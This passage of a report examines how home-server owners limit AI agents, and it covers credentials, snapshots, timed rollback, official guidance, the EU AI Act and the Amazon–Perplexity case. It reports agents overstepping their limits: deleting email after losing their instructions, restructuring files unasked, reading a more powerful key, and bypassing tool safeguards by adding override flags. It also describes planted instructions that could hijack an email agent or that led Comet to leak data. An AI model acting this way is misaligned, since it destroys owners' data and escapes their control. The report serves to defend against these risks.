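Vik also had to fix several problems. Agents that remembered yesterday's disk check skipped today's, so Vik now starts each run with an empty conversation. Two agents sometimes tried to do the same task at once. Some did "helpful" work outside their jobs, such as restructuring files, so Vik listed what each agent may do and must never do. Vik considers the agents good at structured tasks and spotting obvious anomalies, but poor in novel situations.

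Much of this success didn't require so much access. HomeButler's `doctor` command also reports stopped containers, without a model or a shell. Vik's server agent was useful because it read the machines' status and filed a report, which it could have done with a read-only account. The email agent adds a risk, because strangers can write to it and all seven agents run in the same container. If they share an account there, a malicious email could trick the email agent into using the server agent's SSH key. Separate containers would prevent that even if the email agent were tricked.

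### Objections on the Proxmox forum

Broadway presented Proximo to the Proxmox forum in June 2026, in *[Community project] Proximo*, and several members said they wouldn't give an agent any access to the hypervisor. One argued that a model's unpredictable choices don't belong in infrastructure that everything else depends on, and that a dry run doesn't solve this because the model may misread it in a case nobody foresaw. Broadway replied that a person, not the model, should read the plan, and that Proxmox itself limits what the agent's key can do.

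In the post that criticised dry runs, the member also argued that a read-only agent is a monitoring tool, slower and less predictable than ordinary ones, and that letting it write brings back the danger. Broadway conceded that a script is better for a known check. He defended the agent for questions where the owner doesn't know where to look, such as why a machine won't start, and for settings that she changes twice a year and has to relearn each time. He also said that the agent let him try 20 containers in one night.

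Others doubted there was a problem to solve. One member said he spends almost no time managing the hypervisor, and later that he would learn nothing if an agent fixed his container. A reader commenting on websku's post of *CLI agents make self-hosting on a home server easier and fun* reported forgetting how the server works much sooner when someone else does the work, and could no longer remember the rules for adding and removing disks. Bainbridge made the same observation about plant operators.

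Members were also wary of Proximo itself because it was new code from an unknown author, and a model had done much of the programming. This concern is separate from whether agents belong on a hypervisor. A faulty safety tool may leave an owner worse off than having no tool if she relaxes her other limits.

The objection is strongest against giving an agent permanent permission to change the hypervisor. A mistake there can delete any virtual machine along with its snapshots, while a mistake inside one machine usually affects only that machine. Owners make few changes to the hypervisor, so the agent saves them little time. Read-only access is much easier to defend, and so is letting an agent create and delete machines only in a separate pool for experiments, which would have been enough for Broadway's night of testing. Proxmox can restrict a key to one pool, though the test machines still share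 the computer's memory and disks with everything else.

### Limits in instructions, in the tool and on the server

These owners impose similar limits at different places, and the place decides what happens when the model ignores or misunderstands a limit.

Krejczinger's ban on `sudo` and Vik's lists of forbidden actions are written instructions. Instructions take a minute to write and can cover things that are hard to define in software, such as leaving other people's work alone. But they work only if the model follows them, and Yue's agent had lost her instructions when it began deleting email.

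A limit built into a tool holds even if it is no longer in the model's context. HomeButler can't format a disk, because it has no command for that. But an agent that also has a shell can bypass HomeButler. Rules that match the beginning of a command can also allow too much. The OpenCode user noticed that every remote command started with `ssh`, so approving `ssh` would have allowed nearly anything on the server.

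A scoped credential permits only certain actions, and the server enforces that limit by checking the credential with each request. If the credential is read-only, the server refuses a deletion. This is the only one of these limits that still works if the agent finds another tool or follows a planted instruction. On an ordinary Linux server, the owner can restrict an SSH key to a single command, so that a key for checking disk space can't open a shell. The owner also has to make sure that the agent can't read a more powerful key stored nearby, as the agent at PocketOS did.

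Server limits can be crude. An agent with permission to restart the album program can also restart it in the middle of an update. Many home routers have a single administrator account that can do everything. The forum member who looks after relatives' servers noted that a mixture of devices has no common system of permissions, so the limits have to be in the tool. In that case, the tool should hold the passwords and run where the agent can't reach them.

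### How pmox can be safe or unsafe

pmox, the command-line tool for Proxmox introduced earlier, shows how much depends on the credential. By default it only reads. Any change requires the option `--dangerous`, and destructive changes such as deleting a machine also require `--yes`. If an agent leaves out an option, pmox refuses and returns an error code that identifies the missing one.

This prevents accidental changes while the agent is exploring. But the agent writes the command, so it can add both options itself. The documentation tells users to ask for changes explicitly and have the agent add the options then, so the protection partly depends on the agent following written instructions. The owner could set a rule in the harness to refuse any command containing `--dangerous`, but pmox also accepts the setting through an environment variable, which that rule would miss.

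The quick start weakens the protection further by advising homelab users to untick "Privilege Separation", which gives the API token all the permissions of its owner. In the example, that owner is root. Elsewhere, the documentation says pmox needs "one scoped API token", meaning a key with limited permissions. An agent using the quick start's token could run the delete command with both options and face no further check from Proxmox. It could also read the token from the file where the quick start stores it and send the deletion directly to Proxmox.

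An earlier version of the pmox instructions also gave the better option of limiting the token to the privileges it needs. The owner can leave Privilege Separation ticked and give the token Proxmox's built-in read-only role. `pmox health` will still work, and Proxmox will reject a deletion whatever options the agent adds. On the rare occasions when she wants to make a change, she can run the command herself, using a token with more privileges that she keeps in her password manager. Leaving the box unticked saves a few minutes of setting permissions, but that isn't worth the risk on a server that holds the only copy of the family's photos.

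### Updating the album program

Suppose the album program runs in Docker inside a virtual machine, and the photos have a tested backup somewhere the agent can't reach. The owner wants the agent's help with an update she doesn't fully understand.

She starts with a snapshot of the virtual machine's disks so that she can restore them later. Before taking it, she exports the database, as the OpenCode agent's plan advised, because a snapshot taken while a database is writing may include only part of the write. She also checks that the snapshot will include the disk with the photos, since Proxmox can't snapshot every kind of disk. She takes the snapshot from her own account because Proxmox uses one permission for both creating and deleting snapshots, so an agent that could create one could also delete it.

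Next, the agent uses a read-only account to check the installed version and read the new version's release notes and the configuration file that lists the program's containers and volumes. It then writes a plan with the exact commands, the exact version number, each command's expected result, and the conditions under which it should stop.

She reads the plan before approving it. It should name the volume that holds the captions, contain no deletions, and state whether the update will convert the database to a format that the old version can't open. If she can't tell what a command does, she asks the agent to explain it and also looks it up elsewhere. An agent can depart from its plan, so she either approves each command as it comes or has the agent put the commands in a script that it can't edit after she has read it.

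The agent then makes only this change. It doesn't free disk space or adjust the router in the same session, since combining an update with a clean-up destroyed the albums in the earlier example. If the program breaks, she also knows which change caused it.

After an update, the owner does the final check herself. She opens an album whose captions she remembers, uploads a photo and checks that it appears. The agent can look for errors in the log, but its report that the update succeeded isn't enough.

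If the captions are missing, she copies any photos that relatives have uploaded since she took the snapshot, because rolling back would delete them, and then rolls back. That risk is a reason not to let the agent roll back by itself whenever a check fails. If the update worked, she deletes the snapshot after a few days. While the snapshot exists, Proxmox may have to keep the old data, so deleting files inside the virtual machine may not free any space on the physical disk. An agent that doesn't account for this could find the disk still full and look for more files to delete.

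A snapshot usually sits on the same hardware as the original, so it won't help if the disk fails. It also can't reverse anything outside the virtual machine, such as an email the agent has sent or a setting it has changed on the router.

### Network changes that undo themselves

A bad network change can cut the connection the owner needs to repair it. Broadway calls network changes to a live Proxmox machine "unrecoverable" and never lets Proximo apply them. The owner can usually recover using a keyboard and screen attached to the machine, but not if she is at work or abroad.

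Timed rollback lets an owner regain access to a device after a bad settings change cuts her off. The device saves its current settings, applies the new ones and starts a countdown. If a person confirms within the time limit, the new settings stay. Otherwise the device restores the old ones. On Ubuntu, the command `netplan try` applies new network settings and reverts them after two minutes unless the user confirms. Juniper's routers have a similar feature with a default of ten minutes. An owner who has lost contact can't confirm, so the old settings return without her having to work out what went wrong.

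The countdown must run on the device being changed. If it runs on her laptop or in the agent's own loop, the same fault that cuts the connection will keep the rollback from reaching the device. The agent also must not be able to confirm the change, because it might see that its own connection still works and confirm a change that has locked out everyone else. She should confirm only after opening a new connection, because firewalls often let existing connections continue under rules that would block new ones.

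For the DNS address, she could allow five minutes, reconnect her phone to the wifi to pick up the new setting, and open a website she hasn't visited recently. A site she has just used may load even with a wrong address, because devices store recent DNS answers. Timed rollback won't protect her from a malicious DNS server that answers most requests correctly, so she still has to compare the address with the one she wrote down.

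Many home routers don't have this feature. If hers doesn't, she can save a copy of the router's settings, connect by cable and make the change while she is at home and nobody needs the internet. For a firewall on a Linux server, a short script can restore the old rules after five minutes unless she cancels it. She should test the script with a harmless change before relying on it.

### A level of autonomy for each task

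The table lists suggested levels of autonomy for an agent on a home server with a tested backup. The levels are based on how far a mistake can spread, how easily the owner can reverse it, and how much time the agent saves her. Nobody has tested the levels against each other. An owner without a backup should be stricter about everything below the first row.

| Task | What the agent may do | Why, and with what limits |
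|---|---|---|
| Reading logs | Read without asking | Reading can't damage the server. The account should have no write access, no access to Docker itself and no way to send data to other sites, because logs can contain passwords and planted instructions |
| Restarting a service | Restart services on a short list without asking, and ask about the rest | A restart is usually easy to recover from. The list should leave out databases, DNS and remote access, and the tool should stop after one or two failed attempts |
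| Updating a service | Research and plan alone, then wait for approval | An update may convert data permanently. The owner takes a snapshot and a database export first, and the agent updates one service at a time |
| Changing the firewall or router | Propose the exact change, which the owner enters or approves | A mistake can lock her out or expose the whole household. She uses timed rollback where the device offers it, and only she can confirm |
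| Deleting data | List what it would delete, with sizes and locations | She may not be able to recover the files. She runs the deletion herself or schedules a script she has read, and the agent's account can't delete photos, volumes or backups |
| Hypervisor commands | Read with a read-only token, and propose commands for her to type | One command can destroy every virtual machine, and she rarely needs one. A separate token can let the agent create and delete machines in a test pool |

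## What official guidance and law say about supervision

Home-server owners have mostly set limits on their agents by trial and error. Governments, researchers and AI companies have published advice on supervising agents, but nearly all of it is for organisations. Some laws also apply, but few specify how closely a private person should watch an agent on their own machine.

### Recommendations from 2023 to 2026

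OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* in December 2023, when few people had used an agent. The company suggested that a person should approve decisions that are too important to delegate, such as a large, irreversible payment. It also wanted agents to be unable to stop a user from shutting them down, as Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues note in the 2026 Singapore Consensus.

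The Consensus came out of a meeting in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents. One is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. Another is that people should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's work, using controls the agent can't tamper with. Bengio and colleagues cite a Singapore government study of OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Yue's email. The study recommends running the kill switch on a system separate from the agent.

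The Consensus proposes relaxing approvals as an agent proves reliable. Singapore's own framework for agents lists four situations in which an agent should ask for approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behavior, and boundaries the user has set. On the home server, deleting a Docker volume may be irreversible, and a request to read a folder of keys during a disk clean-up would be unusual.

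NIST, the American standards institute, asked for comments on agent security in January 2026 and started an initiative on agent standards in February. In the comments that Bengio and colleagues summarise, Microsoft argued that people should review only higher-impact or uncertain actions. Perplexity and Anthropic warned that users who see many prompts start approving them without scrutiny. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

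In May 2026, six cyber-security agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States issued more detailed government advice, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Taken literally, this would rule out giving an agent a root shell on a server that holds the family's photos. The agencies also suggest considering other solutions for repetitive work, since these may be less risky than an agent. The server's owner could use a scheduled script, for example.

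The agencies want a person to approve actions where a mistake would do serious harm, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. The system's designer or operator, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. A person should also approve any request to delete logs, and the agent should have no permission to write to them.

Some of these recommendations are easy to follow at home. The owner can give the agent its own restricted account and send a copy of the server's logs to a machine that the agent can't reach. Others, such as giving each agent a cryptographic identity or running several independent monitoring systems, are meant for organizations with specialist staff.

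### The evidence behind the advice

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners support their advice mainly with established security practice and invented scenarios. In one scenario, an organisation gives an agent that installs updates broad permission to change files. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow it. The scenario shows how such a loss could happen, but it can't show how often this happens or how many losses an approval prompt would prevent.

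The advice on least privilege is better supported than the advice on human approval, because an account that can't delete the logs would have stopped the agent in this scenario. The agencies also call human oversight an essential prerequisite, but in the experiments described earlier, people often approved harmful requests, so an organisation could follow the advice on approval exactly and still get little protection from it.

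The agencies say that methods for evaluating agents are immature, and they advise organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until those methods improve. Bengio and colleagues want more research on how people supervise agents in real use, and they observe that governance lags behind how developers grant and adjust autonomy.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its rule on human oversight, Article 14, covers only high-risk systems. These are mainly systems used for purposes the Act lists, such as hiring or running critical infrastructure, and safety components of products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, interrupt them with a stop button or something similar, and disregard, override or reverse their output. Providers must also help overseers stay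 aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

The table compares Article 14 with the two recent guidance documents.

| | Singapore Consensus | Six cyber-security agencies | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Advice | Advice to organisations | Law, for high-risk systems |
| Approval | At chosen points, depending on risk and reversibility | Before high-impact actions | No general duty to approve each action |
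| Access | Least privilege | Least privilege, with temporary credentials for powerful actions | Not covered |
| Logs | Enough to reconstruct what the agent did | Comprehensive, and protected from the agent | Covered separately, in Article 12 |
| Stopping | Pause, redirect, stop and undo | Interrupt during the task, reverse afterwards | Stop button or similar |

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and in some cases to August 2, 2028.

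Even then, they will hardly affect the owner of a home server, because an agent that clears her disk or changes her router's settings isn't normally a high-risk system. The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activities from the obligations it places on users ("deployers"). The company that supplies the agent still has its own duties. If she ran a business from the same server, she might lose the exemption, but Article 14 would still apply only if the agent's use were high-risk.

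Article 14 therefore doesn't require her to supervise her agent, and she can't rely on the article to make the agent's maker give her an approval prompt.

### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

The AI Act doesn't settle whether a customer may let an agent use her account on a website that objects. Amazon and Perplexity have been litigating this question in an American court since November 2025. The agent in Perplexity's Comet can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued after asking Perplexity to stop and trying unsuccessfully to block Comet.

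According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025), Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud because its AI tool, Comet, didn't disclose when it was shopping for a real person. Amazon also argued that Comet secretly accessed private accounts and created security risks. Perplexity replied that people have the right to choose their own AI. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that Perplexity accused Amazon of wanting to keep agents out because they "don't have eyeballs" to see its advertising.

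Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, it had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed its computers without authorization or exceeded its authorization. A 2016 ruling in Facebook's case against a company called Power Ventures seemed to help Amazon. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a platform may shut out another company even if users have voluntarily shared their logins with it. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that Power Ventures' access to Facebook counted as unauthorized once it continued after a cease-and-desist letter.

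In March 2026 the trial judge, Maxine Chesney, barred Comet's agent from Amazon while the case continued. She found the question close but thought Amazon was likely to win, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The Ninth Circuit put her order on hold that month and overturned it on August 4.

The appeals judges decided that Perplexity's users, rather than Perplexity, had probably accessed Amazon's computers. The users had done so through their own computers, and the agent was "a tool, not a person". This distinguished the case from Facebook's. The judges were also concerned that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminally liable for using agents. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision but stresses that it is narrow, because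 the judges expressly declined to create a legal regime for agents.

They also called Amazon's security argument "weak" because the company had offered little evidence, according to Bristows' *Agentic AI*. This finding was about the harm Amazon had proved, so it doesn't mean Comet is safe for customers. In the tests described earlier, planted instructions often got Comet to leak its user's private data.

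Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on September 10 the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then amended its complaint. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon now claims Perplexity told the appeals court something its own servers contradicted. This could matter a great deal because Perplexity won on the basis that its users did the accessing.

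*Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on December 1 that, in the latest ruling, a federal judge dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. No court has yet decided the whole case.

### Whether the user's permission is enough

For now, the Ninth Circuit thinks a customer's permission probably keeps the maker of a tool like Comet from breaking the CFAA. The result might differ for an agent that runs on its maker's servers, because the maker would then do more of the accessing itself. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, expects courts to look closely at what each company does to help its users' agents.

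A user's permission doesn't override a website's terms of service. The appeals judges noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate its users' access through those terms. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points out that Amazon's rules on agents apply to customers who use or allow one, so the customer may be the one breaking them. Breaking a contract is much less serious than hacking, and IAPP argues that it isn't enough for a claim under the CFAA. But a shop might close the customer's account, and she could lose her order history or digital purchases.

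The ruling that protected Perplexity also treats the user as the person who accesses the site. If the owner's agent found and used someone else's password, much as the research model described earlier found crypto wallets it could open, the same reasoning might make her the person who accessed the account. The CFAA covers only intentional access, so it would be hard to hold her liable under that law for a break-in she neither wanted nor expected. Her defence would be weaker if she had ignored signs that the agent was doing it.

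### Who bears the loss

The Ninth Circuit left open whether Perplexity could be liable for its agent's actions under tort law, which covers civil claims for harm. Bengio and colleagues say methods for attributing responsibility for agents' failures are still at an early stage. OpenAI proposed in 2023 that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes, but the proposal didn't settle who should pay.

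Suppose an agent orders two routers when the owner wanted one. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, programs acting for two parties can form a contract even if no person reviewed it. The order therefore probably binds her, and her simplest remedy is to return the extra router. In the EU, she can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days. A bank might refuse to treat the charge as fraud because she logged in herself and gave the agent the job. The outcome would be less clear if a planted instruction had caused the purchase.

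If an agent deletes a user's photos, the user would have to bring a claim against the agent's maker, whose terms may limit what the user can recover. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, should help private users. It treats software as a product and counts the destruction of personal files as damage. The user would still generally have to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the loss, which is difficult without a full log of the agent's commands. Money also can't replace the photos, which have almost no market value.

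Her relatives' position is even less certain. They might blame her for giving the agent access to their pictures, or the agent's maker for the deletion, but neither the AI Act's oversight rules nor the Amazon ruling deals with a loss inside a family. The six agencies want organisations to decide in advance who is responsible for an agent's errors. Bengio and colleagues would make whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for reversing its effects. On a home server, that is the owner, who can reverse a deletion only if she has a backup.
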